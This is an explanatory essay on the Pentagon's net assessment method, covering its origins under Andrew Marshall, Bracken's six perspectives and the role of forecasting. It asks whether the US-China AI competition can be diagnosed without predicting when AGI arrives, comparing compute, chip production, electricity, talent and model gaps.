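# Net assessment and AGI timelines: can a competition be diagnosed without predicting when AGI arrives?

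## What is net assessment, and why does it diagnose instead of predict?

Net assessment is a way of comparing two or more rivals over a long period, considering each side's strengths, weaknesses and habits together. The United States Department of Defense developed it during the Cold War to study the military competition with the Soviet Union, and from 1973 to 2015 the economist Andrew Marshall directed the small Pentagon office that practised it. It produces a diagnosis, an account of where a competition stands and what drives it, which senior officials can use to make strategy. An assessor who keeps to the method does not tell those officials what to buy or predict who will win or when.

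Net assessment remained in use after the Soviet Union collapsed. Skypek (2010), in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*, thought it still suited a world in which China and India were gaining military power. Britain opened its own office in 2021, according to Schäfer, Verbovszky and Schaal's *Net Assessment als strategische Analysefähigkeit* (2026), a German review of the literature. The Pentagon dissolved Marshall's old office in 2025 and later rebuilt it in a reduced form. Rivalry over advanced AI, above all between the United States and China, now makes prediction harder to avoid, because the result may depend on when a single technology arrives.

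### Marshall's definition

American officials had compared their forces with Soviet ones before Marshall did. From 1953, a subcommittee of the National Security Council, the president's forum for foreign and defence policy, wrote yearly evaluations of a nuclear war between the two countries, usually looking no more than two years ahead. The subcommittee was trying to imagine one event in detail. After the report of January 1956, President Eisenhower noted in his diary that in the exercise the United States had suffered practically total economic collapse and about 65 percent of the population needed medical care. The Johnson administration abolished the group at the request of Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense.

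In November 1971 President Nixon, dissatisfied with what the intelligence agencies told him about Soviet forces, created a Net Assessment Group on the Council's staff. Marshall came to lead it from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, where he had worked since 1949. Watts (2017), in *Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments*, reprints the central passage of Marshall's memorandum "The Nature and Scope of Net Assessments". In it, Marshall described net assessment as "a careful comparison of U.S. weapon systems, forces, and policies" with those of other countries. He wanted it to cover forces, doctrine, training and logistics, as well as how each side designs and buys its equipment and how that affects cost and delivery times. He also wrote, in a sentence later writers often cite, "The use of net assessment is intended to be diagnostic." An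 assessment would show where each side was efficient or inefficient and where one had a comparative advantage. It would not include recommendations about the size or structure of forces.

Sources disagree about the date of this memorandum, but 1972 is the safer choice. Watts gives August 16, 1972, and Skypek gives April 10, 1973. Skypek's reference has the same date and archive number as another Marshall memorandum, "National Net Assessment", so he has probably confused the two. Marshall's own chronology of the effort, filed with Kissinger's *Program for National Net Assessment* (1973), also supports the earlier year. It does not list the memorandum, but it records that the group proposed its first study on August 1, 1972, that the secretary of defense objected partly because nobody had a well-understood methodology, and that by mid-September the group was proposing a short study to define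 the "nature and purposes" of the work. A paper on nature and scope fits those weeks well.

These early papers contrast "diagnostic" with "prescriptive". The April 1973 memorandum, which Skypek quotes, told assessors to aim at diagnosis "rather than recommended actions". In *National Security Decision Memorandum 224*, Kissinger informed the departments concerned that President Nixon had approved a programme of national assessments after reviewing a paper by an interagency group. That paper named diagnosis as the primary role of net assessment and defined it as "the clarification and structuring of emerging national security related problems or opportunities". Marshall listed four questions for an assessor to answer, which were whether the United States has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse or better, and what its underlying causes are. None of this rules out forecasting,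 and the question of whether a problem is getting worse or better is already partly about the future.

The founding definition excludes advice, while the exclusion of prediction comes from how people have practised and described net assessment since. Marshall conceded that it could not supply clear predictions or concrete advice, according to *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall*, a hostile essay in The National Interest whose author thinks Marshall pursued a policy agenda anyway. Half a century later, Schäfer and colleagues summed up the literature by putting relative strengths and weaknesses at the centre of the method and explicitly setting aside forecasts of single futures.

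The National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 186* (1973) commissioned the first net assessment, a comparison of what it cost each superpower to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces. It asked for the status of the competition, the trends in it, and the areas of American advantage or disadvantage. Soon afterwards Marshall moved to the Pentagon, and in 1976 he gave his staff a format. Watts reports that an assessment was to open with a basic judgment of the balance in light of both sides' objectives. It would then cover long-term trends, key asymmetries (differences between the rivals in resources, organisation or habits that give one of them an advantage) and the main uncertainties, and close with emerging problems or opportunities. Marshall gave little other guidance. He compared the job to writing a doctoral dissertation and expected his staff to work out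 how to do it themselves, which many of them found frustrating.

His office's 1978 assessment of the balance in Europe is a good example. The analysts scored the ground forces in Central Europe by a weighted count of armour, anti-tank weapons and other firepower. On that count, the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, led NATO by 1.5 to 1 in 1965 and by 1.85 to 1 in 1977. The analysts could show from these figures that the Western position was deteriorating, and how fast, without predicting when a war might start or who would win it. The same trend had already prompted William Perry, a senior Pentagon official, to start the "offset strategy", a programme of stealth aircraft, precision weapons and computerised battle networks meant to make up for Soviet numbers. Perry chose that remedy, and the diagnosis would have been equally true if he had chosen to buy more tanks.

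### Bracken's six perspectives

Marshall declined to write a manual, so outsiders learn the method from people who worked around him. The most usable account is Bracken's *Net Assessment* (2006), a practical guide for military officers. Bracken, a Yale professor, had taken part in many net assessments. He calls net assessment a practice, not an art or a science, and divides it into six perspectives.

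He begins with strategic interaction, in which each side acts partly in response to the other. Someone therefore has to study both sides together, which is why the assessment is called "net", as in net profit. Large governments do this badly because they split the work between departments that guard their information. In the 1950s, RAND's analysts overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because nobody had told them that the Bison and Bear bombers had unreliable engines and that few could have reached the United States. The handful of intelligence officers who knew this could not discuss it, and readers in the Pentagon had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

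Bracken's perspective on bureaucratic behaviour follows from the same observation. Soviet design bureaus with political influence or famous teams got more than their share of the defence budget, which was not distributed to exploit American weaknesses. An analyst who saw a master plan behind the resulting weapons was mistaken. Bracken illustrates another perspective, strategic asymmetry, with General Motors. In the 1970s the company watched Ford and Chrysler, which used the same technology and hired from the same labour markets, and paid too little attention to Toyota and Nissan, which handled production and inventory in a fundamentally different way. He attributes thirty years of lost market share to this mistake.

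Another perspective is "getting things right with a little thought". Bracken claims that institutions study familiar questions exhaustively and neglect important ones, so a modest effort on a neglected question can be very valuable. He heard Herman Kahn of the Hudson Institute tell a Pentagon audience that Kahn's colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When challenged, Kahn explained that he had assigned two junior people to the question for a couple of days, which was more thought than the whole department had given it.

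Bracken also treats strategy as multifaceted. A workable strategy combines organisation, personnel and technology, and "a military second to none" fails as a strategy because it doesn't specify who gets what. Head-to-head rivalry is only one of the forces that shape a competition, along with others such as access to energy. The remaining perspective, the long time span, matters most for AI and is discussed more fully below.

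### The four methods, and how they differ from systems analysis

Bracken lists scenarios, war games, trend analysis and considered judgment as the most common methods in individual studies. Skypek describes how they fit together. The assessor collects long series of figures, such as weapons purchases or defence spending, in which the change from one year to the next looks trivial. Extending the series yields several plausible futures, or scenarios, which typically reach twenty to twenty-five years ahead. A war game then puts people inside a scenario. A Blue team plays the United States or an ally, a Red team plays the adversary, and a Control team referees. Playing Red makes analysts reason from the rival's position, which helps keep them from assuming that the rival thinks as they do.

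Skypek illustrates the value of trends with two invented neighbouring countries, Green and Orange. Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision munitions for them. Then its economy grows quickly and it buys the munitions. Green has the same number of aircraft as before, but Orange, which has nothing comparable, suddenly faces a much stronger neighbour. An assessor who had followed both Green's aircraft and its economy would have seen that this could happen, without knowing the year.

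Marshall put great weight on considered judgment. He wrote that the most productive resource in the work was "sustained hard intellectual effort".

Unlike systems analysis, the technique McNamara's Pentagon had relied on, all four methods can be used on a badly defined problem. A systems analyst needs a stated objective, a set of options, a budget and a measure for scoring the options, and then works out which option achieves the most for the money. The choice of an Air Force bomber can be framed this way, but the question of how the United States is faring against the Soviet Union cannot, because the objectives are disputed, the Soviet Union reacts to what the United States does, and there is no agreed measure of success. According to Spevacek's *Net Assessment*, an overview written for the US Agency for International Development, the Pentagon adopted net assessment because systems analysis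 had proved limited when applied to the superpower competition.

RAND's economists called the difficulty of choosing a yardstick "the criterion problem", and Marshall was among those who saw it in RAND's own huge study of strategic bombing, finished in 1950. Watts wrote a book arguing that no general rule for choosing a yardstick exists. One of his cases is the submarine war in the Atlantic. In November 1942 German submarines sank nearly 730,000 gross registered tons of shipping, while Germany lost 13 boats. Watts argues that the facts do not show that Germany came close to cutting Britain's supply line, although many observers then and since have concluded from monthly tonnage that it did. He also argues that aggregate losses give little insight into why the Allies won.

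The looser methods are harder to check than an optimisation, which a reader can verify line by line. If two assessors weigh the same trends and reach different diagnoses, no calculation will settle which is right, and Watts accepts that the choice of measure always contains a subjective element. Bracken's advice to "model simple and think complex" is sensible, but it gives a reader few ways to tell good thinking from bad.

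### Why assessors hold back from prediction

Much of what decides a long competition happens inside organisations that outsiders see poorly. In 1970 Marshall attempted an overall comparison of American and Soviet forces for a panel initiated by Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser. Watts reports that he mostly ended up listing obstacles. The two sides had built such different forces that comparing them weapon by weapon was of little use, and intelligence on Soviet logistics, training and readiness was thin or missing. He could reach a conclusion only about cost. An American F-4 fighter cost about $4 million and a Soviet MiG-21 about $1 million, so the United States was possibly pricing itself out of the competition. Soviet intentions were even harder to judge. American analysts learned how often they had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness only after the Cold War, in private conversations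 with former high-ranking Soviet officials. Anyone forecasting the outcome in 1970 would have needed all of this information, plus a theory of how each bureaucracy would respond to the other for decades.

This seems the best reason for restraint. It is specifically about two large organisations reacting to each other, and the evidence for it comes from the assessors' own work.

The poor record of long-range prediction is a weaker reason to diagnose instead of predict than people usually think. Bracken quotes a 1950 claim that man would never walk on the moon and a 1955 claim that American demand for electronic computers would come to about three machines. In his experience, though, failing to make any estimate is more common than making a wrong one, so he rejects the usual conclusion that forecasting is hopeless. He treats a wrong estimate as a failure of methodology and a missing one as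 a failure of imagination. Lists of bad predictions are also poor evidence against forecasting, because whoever compiled them picked the predictions that failed. Bracken therefore doesn't support a ban on forecasting, even though his guide is a standard description of a method that avoids it.

Bracken thinks that recommending a strategy is the policymaker's job, as did William Clements, the deputy secretary of defense, in 1973. Taken literally, this is a reason to withhold advice, not forecasts. It applies to forecasts only if the outcome of a competition depends partly on what the policymaker does next, because an assessor who predicts the outcome has then assumed the decision that the assessment was supposed to inform. That premise is hard to dispute for outcomes the policymaker can change. A prediction in 1977 that NATO would lose a war in Europe would have been a prediction about Perry's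 choices as much as about Soviet tanks. But the division of labour between analyst and official gives no reason to avoid predicting events that are largely outside the policymaker's control, such as the ageing of a rival's population or, to a lesser degree, the date of a technical discovery.

### Choosing the time span

Bracken observes that officials tend to follow either the news cycle or the change of administration every four or eight years. Both hide slow change. His example is China and Taiwan. He grants that it is important to ask whether Beijing will decide to attack, but an analyst who watches only for that decision will miss a military buildup that is small in any single year. Twenty years before he wrote, China had almost no missiles facing Taiwan. By 2006 it had over 800, many of which could reach well beyond the island.

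That is an average of about forty missiles a year, which would hardly alarm anyone reading a single annual report. Over two decades, the buildup changed Taiwan's military position and had implications for the rest of East Asia. An assessor could establish this without any view on whether or when an attack would come. The example makes the strongest case for diagnosis over prediction, because an assessor could see, measure and use the slow trend but could do none of this with the date of a war.

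Bracken wants officials to look further than the next election, but he nowhere says that a net assessment must cover decades. He asks them for "consciously thinking about the time span of the competition you are in", which means the assessor has to choose and defend a span for each competition. Long spans are customary. Schäfer and colleagues give ten to thirty years as the usual span, Skypek's scenarios run to twenty-five, and Spevacek cites a 1990 report in which the Institute for Defense Analyses described assessors studying patterns of behaviour that go back twenty years or more. For missiles opposite Taiwan, twenty years was right because the build-up took twenty years. A faster competition would call for a shorter span.

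### The difficulty that AGI presents

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, so a forecast of its arrival means little without the forecaster's definition. Transformative AI is AI that affects the economy and power about as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it counts as AGI. A timeline is a forecast, usually a probability distribution, of when AGI or transformative AI will arrive. Takeoff speed is how fast AI capability rises once AI does much of the work of improving AI.

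Assessors study slow change, but in a competition over AI the decisive event may come early and take effect abruptly. An analyst of the Taiwan Strait could add forty missiles a year to the chart and revise the diagnosis gradually. If AGI arrives within a few years, and capability then climbs steeply over months, most of a twenty-year assessment will describe conditions that no longer hold.

Bracken gives a somewhat reassuring example of how net assessment can handle sudden events. In the summer of 1941 the journalist John Gunther interviewed leaders across Asia, and that October he reported as common knowledge that Britain was the strongest military power there. Within a few days in late 1941 and early 1942 that belief collapsed, and Britain turned out to be a distant third behind the United States and Japan. Bracken attributes this to perceptions of power lagging behind real shifts in it.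 Japan and the United States had already overtaken Britain, and the attack on Pearl Harbor only made this plain. A careful assessor in 1940 could have found the shift without predicting the attack.

The arrival of AGI might likewise be a sudden event that exposes advantages in computing power, talent and industry that the two countries had built up over years. An assessor could then measure those advantages now without predicting the date. But AGI might create the advantage, if the first country to build it pulls ahead before the other can respond. In that case, Bracken's instruction to choose the time span consciously is hard to follow without a forecast of when AGI will arrive. An assessor who chooses twenty years is assuming that early arrival is unlikely or unimportant, and one who chooses three is assuming the opposite.

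## Does net assessment really do without forecasts?

An assessor relies on a view of the future when choosing a time span, and in other ways too. Advocates often recommend net assessment because it depends less on prediction than rival methods do. *Breaking the Move-Countermove Cycle*, an article on American technology policy, recommends it for this reason in the same paragraph that describes assessors evaluating trends a decade or more ahead. The two statements are compatible only because "prediction" can mean several different things.

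### Four kinds of prediction

The 1978 assessment of Europe can illustrate them. In it, the Warsaw Pact's lead grew from 1.5 to 1 in 1965 to 1.85 to 1 in 1977. An analyst with those figures could have made any of the following statements about 1989, though none comes from Marshall's office.

- A point forecast gives a single value or date, without a range or probabilities: "In 1989 the Pact will lead by 2.2 to 1."
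- A probability distribution spreads the forecaster's belief over many values: "The chance of a lead above 2 to 1 is 60 percent, and the chance of a lead above 2.5 to 1 is 10 percent."
- A conditional forecast states what would follow if something else held, and makes no claim about how likely that is: "If the Pact led by 2.2 to 1 and attacked without warning, NATO would lose ground within days."
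- An extrapolated trend extends a series at its past rate: "The lead grew by 0.35 in twelve years, and another twelve years at that rate would bring it to 2.2."

The extrapolated trend and the point forecast give the same number, but an analyst who extrapolates has not yet committed to the claim that the trend will continue. Anyone who bases a plan on the number has.

Net assessors avoid point forecasts of wars and outcomes. *Andy Marshall's Century* (2019), a Foreign Policy Research Institute essay by someone who knew Marshall, says he thought predictions a dangerous foundation for national security because so many had failed, and wanted officials to consider a wider range of scenarios instead. The essay also recounts a conversation with him about a conference held soon after India's nuclear tests of May 1998, where an advocate of globalisation had assured the audience that American sanctions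 would force India to give up its weapons. Marshall considered this an illusion. His judgment was itself a forecast, and it was more accurate than the advocate's, since India has enlarged its arsenal.

Probabilities are uncommon in net assessment, though no principle excludes them. Marshall's 1976 format had a place for the main uncertainties but not for how likely each possibility was. Conditional forecasts are routine, since every war game explores what would happen if the two sides were in a given situation. Extrapolated trends are just as central. Skypek lists trend analysis first among his four "pillars" of the method, alongside doctrine, asymmetries and scenarios, and includes "forward-looking" in his definition of the method.

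Assessors also forecast what a rival will have and do. In his hostile essay in The National Interest, the political scientist Michael Desch quotes a 1966 paper in which Marshall described the task as estimating an opponent's military posture "and, in particular, his future military posture". *Surviving and shaping long term competitions*, a 2023 forum post on lessons from net assessment, gives better forecasting of a rival's behaviour as the benefit of studying asymmetries. So the method avoids forecasting only the outcome of the competition and the dates of decisive events. Assessors can still forecast capabilities, habits and trends.

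### Prediction and conjecture

Five years before Marshall took over his Pentagon office, two Princeton scholars tried to work out how much of the future a military planner can know. They were Klaus Knorr, a political scientist, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist who helped found game theory. Their *Political Conjecture in Military Planning* (1968) advised the Office of Naval Research on weapons that would be needed five, ten or fifteen years later.

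They called reliable prediction of the political world hopeless. To show this, they divided the sixty years before 1967 into fifteen-year periods and listed the great events that nobody could have predicted at the start of each. For 1937 to 1952, the list includes the Second World War, nuclear weapons and the communist victory in China. The list is selective, so their explanation is more convincing. A war or a revolution has many causes, and a forecaster does not know in advance which will matter, how much, or how they will affect one another. They note that physicists have the same trouble predicting where a particular leaf will land. Population is easier to forecast because it sums a very large number of births and deaths and changes slowly.

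Planners still have to commit money years before they know what the weapons will be for. Some respond by leaving politics out and comparing weapons on cost and performance. Knorr and Morgenstern point out that these planners are in effect assuming the world will stay as it is, which is itself a forecast and, in their view, very likely a false one. Others prepare for the worst future they can imagine, but they still have to guess what rivals will be capable of, and their preparations may waste money or provoke the arms race they feared.

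The authors propose conjecture as an alternative to prediction and define it as "reasoned inference from admittedly defective evidence". They concede that no sharp line divides the two and that conjecture could be called a low order of prediction. The two differ mostly in how much confidence the analyst claims, so saying that assessors only conjecture would be a weak defence of net assessment.

Their ranking of how hard different things are to conjecture about is more useful. Events such as the outbreak of a war are the hardest. A government's predispositions, such as its attitude to military risk, are easier, and tangible capabilities such as missiles are easier still. The near future is usually easier than the distant one. Early in 1967, they argue, intelligence services should have been able to judge with considerable confidence who would win a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours,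 but nobody should have expected them to forecast that it would start in June. This is a good example of a diagnosis that needed no date, although they wrote it after Israel had won, when the answer looked obvious.

Knorr and Morgenstern thought planners could still do a good deal. A planner cannot know which country the United States will next enter to fight insurgents, but can expect it to be far away, probably tropical, and short of roads and ports, which is enough to guide the design of equipment. For a great power such as the Soviet Union, where the details matter more, they recommended describing several possible futures. In one of theirs, Moscow was so worried about China that it wanted stable relations with the West, which is close to what happened in the early 1970s. Planners could assign tentative probabilities to these futures if they kept revising them. Knorr and Morgenstern warned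 against planning mainly for the most plausible future, because it was very likely to be wrong. They advised preparing for the worst future only to the extent that the resulting forces would still suit the others.

They also recommended looking for "strong" trends, which are rooted in conditions that rarely change suddenly. For example, nationalism in host countries was making American overseas bases harder to keep. A planner in 1968 could expect fewer bases over the next ten or fifteen years without knowing which governments would close which ones. The lasting asymmetries that net assessors look for closely resemble these trends.

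### Why "enduring" is a forecast

The National Institute for Public Policy (2024) describes an asymmetry of this kind. Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus concluded that the German invasion had predisposed the Soviet Union to invest heavily in defending its territory against air attack. Unlike the United States, the Soviet Union had a separate air defence service with a commanding position in the military.

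Suppose an American official decides to exploit this habit by building bombers, so that Moscow keeps spending on air defence what it might otherwise spend on attack. The evidence for the habit comes from past Soviet budgets, but the bombers may take ten years to build and then serve for another twenty, and the plan works only if the habit lasts into those years. An assessor who calls the habit "enduring" is forecasting that it will. If the Soviet leadership abolishes the air defence service in the fifth year, the forecast the official relied on will have been wrong, even though the description of past budgets remains true.

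The assessor could describe only the present. But that diagnosis would give an official no reason to start a thirty-year programme unless the official supplied the missing forecast. The assessor would then be in the same position as Knorr and Morgenstern's planner who leaves politics out.

Marshall himself reasoned from persistence. In a May 1994 memo, excerpted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), he was willing to shrink the armed forces further, if necessary, to free resources for long-term goals. His reason was that the United States faced no immediate large-scale threat and so had time to think. That advice was sound only if the favourable position lasted long enough for the thinking to produce results.

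A defender of the method can accept all this and correctly reply that the forecast is much weaker than naming a date. Let L be how much longer an asymmetry will last and H the period over which a decision depends on it. Calling the asymmetry enduring means claiming that P(L > H), the probability that it outlasts that period, is close to 1. A forecaster who gives a full distribution for L commits to that probability and many others. For a thirty-year bomber programme, the assessor need not know whether the Soviet habit will last 35 years or 60. Knorr and Morgenstern's ranking also supports the reply, because a habit built into a large organisation is easier to judge than the date of an event.

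Whether the weaker forecast is also safe depends on H. In April 1972, in a RAND report that Desch quotes, Marshall wrote that the arms competition with the Soviet Union would be "prolonged—indeed, for planning purposes, endless". The words "for planning purposes" make this partly a working assumption, although he also stated outright that the competition would continue. The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. If someone had asked every April from 1972 to 1991 whether it would still exist a year later, "yes" would have been right 19 times out of 20. If they had asked about ten years later, "yes" would have been right only 10 times. A longer rivalry would give better scores, but in any rivalry that ends, claims of persistence get riskier as the period lengthens, and they fail at the turning points, where a strategist has the most to lose.

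Assumptions about a rival's habits can fail over short periods too. Knorr and Morgenstern recount that in 1962 American intelligence detected a build-up of Soviet missiles in Cuba but doubted that they were ballistic, because placing ballistic missiles there did not fit its estimate of what Soviet leaders were inclined to do. The analysts had expected those inclinations to persist and discounted evidence that they had changed.

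A lasting advantage can also be a poor measure of who is winning. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Topography of Geopolitics*, the Soviet Union overtook the United States in the late 1960s on the Composite Index of National Capability, a standard index of national power, and was still ahead when it collapsed. The index counts sheer scale and leaves out efficiency. An assessor who relied on it in 1975 to report an enduring Soviet lead would have badly misjudged the competition, even though the lead on the index did last.

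The defender's reply therefore holds when H is short compared with the time the asymmetry could plausibly last and the assessor can explain what keeps the asymmetry in place. The Soviet air defence service met the second condition well, but a trend line with no known cause doesn't meet it.

### The record and the dispute over it

Admirers of net assessment tend to praise it for its forecasts. In their biography of Marshall, *The Last Warrior* (2015), Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts, who both came out of his circle, credit him with an ability to "peer further into the future than most others in the U.S. government". Hoffman, in *Net Assessment and Military Strategy*, his review of the book with the same title, counts a "willingness to anticipate the future" among the office's distinguishing traits. This praise is odd for a method that is supposed to set prediction aside, but it gives outsiders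 a claim they can check.

China is the admirers' best example. In the 1994 memo, Marshall complained that the Pentagon was paying little attention to major competitors that might emerge in 20 to 30 years, or between 2014 and 2024. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, he saw the growth of Japan, China and later India as Asia's return to history, and expected it to end decades in which the region's big powers had largely accepted American dominance. CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), which protests the closure of the office, credits the office's analysts with concluding in the 1990s, when few people in Washington saw China as a future threat, that it intended to build the capabilities to overturn the American-led order.

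This was a good forecast of a serious rival within a range of years. Desch objects that plenty of other strategists foresaw China's rise without net assessment. His objection doesn't make the forecast less accurate, but it does make it weaker evidence for the method. He adds that China relies on the asymmetric warfare that weaker powers have always used, not on the mature "revolution in military affairs" that Marshall expected information technology and precision weapons to bring. Marshall's claim about that revolution is hard to judge as right or wrong because he called it a "hypothesis or conjecture" for the next 20 to 30 years and said that nobody could foresee its character.

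The dispute over the Soviet defence burden, the share of the economy that went to the military, is harder to settle. Krepinevich and Watts think Marshall's pursuit of an accurate figure may have been his most important contribution in the last decade of the Cold War. A review of *The Last Warrior* gives the CIA's estimate as low as 6 percent in the mid-1970s and Marshall's as above 30 percent in the late 1980s. These estimates are more than a decade apart, so the gap between them does not measure the disagreement at any one time.

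A burden estimate is a measurement, but a forecast of the competition depends on it. A country that spends 6 percent of its output on defence can keep up an arms race for a very long time, while one that spends over 30 percent probably cannot. Desch asks why Marshall felt such urgency about a competition he had called endless if he knew that the Soviet economy was in deep trouble. Marshall may have changed his mind after 1972, or he may have thought that a failing rival would stay dangerous for decades. Desch also disputes that the CIA did so badly. According to a declassified study he cites, the agency's publications had made clear by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economy. In a 1991 letter, Marshall called the agency's cost estimates the major foundation of his office's work on military investment. Gao (2021), in *缔造净评估*, a Chinese review of the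 biography, argues that the whole method is weakened by the difficulty of guaranteeing good data, and this dispute supports that criticism.

Desch's clearest example of a threat Marshall missed is terrorism, which he thinks Marshall ignored before September 11, 2001 because he was preoccupied with China and new military technology. Net assessment is designed to compare long-term rivals, not to detect a small group planning an attack, so this criticism is somewhat unfair to the method, though it is a fairer objection to the claim that Marshall saw further than everyone else.

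Desch also suspects net assessment has survived because it is so vague. Marshall once advised Donald Rumsfeld to think of the Soviet competition as a chess game, but never told him which moves to make. Krepinevich and Watts admit that the method offers much more diagnosis than prescription, and that Marshall did little to ease other officials' mistrust. In his defence, they note that he diagnosed weaknesses in the Warsaw Pact's forces, challenged worst-case estimates of the threat to NATO, and anticipated an easy American victory over Iraq in 1991. However, Zhang (2018), in *推动美国国防战略调整的幕后之手*, thinks net assessment exaggerates risks and follows American ideology.

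All this testimony is harder to weigh because the people giving it have interests at stake. Desch reports that the think tank where Krepinevich and Watts worked received nearly $3 million a year from Marshall's office, about 40 percent of its budget. Zhang works for the Chinese military's own research academy.

Secrecy keeps anyone from resolving the dispute. By Desch's count, the government had declassified only one of the roughly 25 net assessments the office had produced by the end of 2014, a 1992 report on the revolution in military affairs. The public record has grown since then, and Hoffman credits Watts with pointing readers to more Cold War documents, but it is still thin. Marshall's 1972 report on the Soviet competition stayed secret until March 2010, according to a stamp on RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), a German translation of the report's summary. By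 contrast, the CIA released 859 documents on the Soviet Union in a single day in 2001, and the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Releases Secret Cold War Documents About Soviets* (2001) reported from them that American analysts had overestimated Soviet power.

With so few assessments public, outsiders can't calculate how often the office was right. The known successes are mostly those that Marshall's friends remember, and his critics have no full list of failures. Even the declassified papers reached the public largely through insiders. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2012) credits Watts and Andrew May, both longtime associates of Marshall, with years of work to get them released. The released papers are therefore not a random sample. The evidence shows that net assessors make forecasts, but not whether their forecasts are better than those of other analysts.

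### When leaving out the date does no harm

An assessor does not have to predict a date for everything, and a date would not improve most of the good examples of the method, such as the missile build-up opposite Taiwan. Leaving out the date does no harm when the diagnosis is the same for every plausible date.

An assessor can check whether a diagnosis depends on when AGI arrives by listing the plausible dates, writing the diagnosis that would follow from each, and comparing them. If the diagnoses are the same, the assessor can leave the date out. But suppose the United States comes out ahead if AGI arrives in three years, and China comes out ahead if it arrives in fifteen. An assessor who reports that either country is ahead has chosen between those dates without defending the choice. The check itself requires a loose forecast, because the assessor has to decide which dates are plausible.

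## Does the answer to who is ahead depend on when AGI arrives?

To run that check on the United States and China, an assessor needs to know how large each important asymmetry is and how fast it is growing or shrinking. The rate matters as much as the size because a large advantage that shrinks quickly can disappear before AGI arrives. Analysts most often discuss asymmetries in the stock of AI chips, the capacity to make more, electricity, talent, and the quality of the leading models.

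### The main differences between the United States and China

AI developers train and run their models on specialised chips, whose computing power is called "compute". *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the American share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about 75 percent and the Chinese share at 15 percent. Newer figures are worse for China. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. According to Epoch's yearly figures, as reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*, the American share was 60 to 63 percent from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

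Counting chips instead of computing power understates the American lead, because China's chips are weaker. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, a ratio of about three to one. (The paper also gives 4.8 million for China in one place, but the items listed there add up to 4.6 million.) Epoch's figures put the ratio of computing power at about seven to one.

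Much of China's compute comes through routes that Washington wants to close. Epoch estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. (Analysts use the H100, a chip that began shipping in 2022, as a unit of compute.) The middle estimate is about a third of China's total, which would therefore be roughly 2 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* credits Google alone with about 5 million. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimates that such remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggling a further fifth (Hindustan Times, *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*). In November 2026 the American government restricted Chinese access to overseas data centres, so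 part of this supply may disappear (Miller, *The chip war’s next battleground*).

Existing stocks of AI chips matter less than they seem to because production is growing so fast. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, chips sold in the latest twelve months make up about 60 percent of all compute ever sold. If China could manufacture good chips at scale, the US stockpile would preserve the American lead for only a few years.

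China can't currently match Nvidia's AI chips in performance or volume. Its leading chip designer, Huawei, relies on the state-backed manufacturer SMIC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's most powerful chip delivers about half the performance of an Nvidia H100, and Huawei's total 2026 output will provide less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Epoch thinks that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei has no access to foreign memory, and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Memory is the main bottleneck. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has started producing a type that its South Korean competitors began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable. SMIC has similar trouble with processors. Heffernan's opinion piece *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate that 26 percent of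 the chips SMIC makes on its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90 percent at its Taiwanese rival TSMC.

China could become almost self-sufficient in AI processors while falling further behind in compute. The bank UBS estimates that domestic firms could supply nearly 90 percent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 percent in 2025. But this is a share of the Chinese market, so it would rise even if China made no more chips than before and bought fewer foreign ones.

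China's clearest advantage is electricity. It added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025, according to Heffernan, who thinks energy will decide the contest. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. However, China does not yet have enough chips to use this advantage fully. Heffernan estimates that all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. Plentiful power does let Huawei compensate for weak chips by linking more of them together, which uses more electricity.

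The evidence on talent is thinner and doesn't include a rate of change that an assessor could extrapolate. TIME cites an analysis of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which found that China produces far more top AI researchers than the United States, though many end up working in the United States. It also cites a Stanford analysis of the team behind R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that came close to the best American systems in early 2025. More than half of those researchers had never left China to study or work. If more Chinese researchers stay at home, the United States will lose some of the immigrants it has relied on. A Shanghai investor quoted by Hindustan Times fears the opposite, that engineers will leave China because they cannot get chips there.

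Analysts usually express the gap between the leading models in months. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese developers have been about six months behind for some time. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 6.5 months. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Epoch found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and the American model Claude Opus 5.5.

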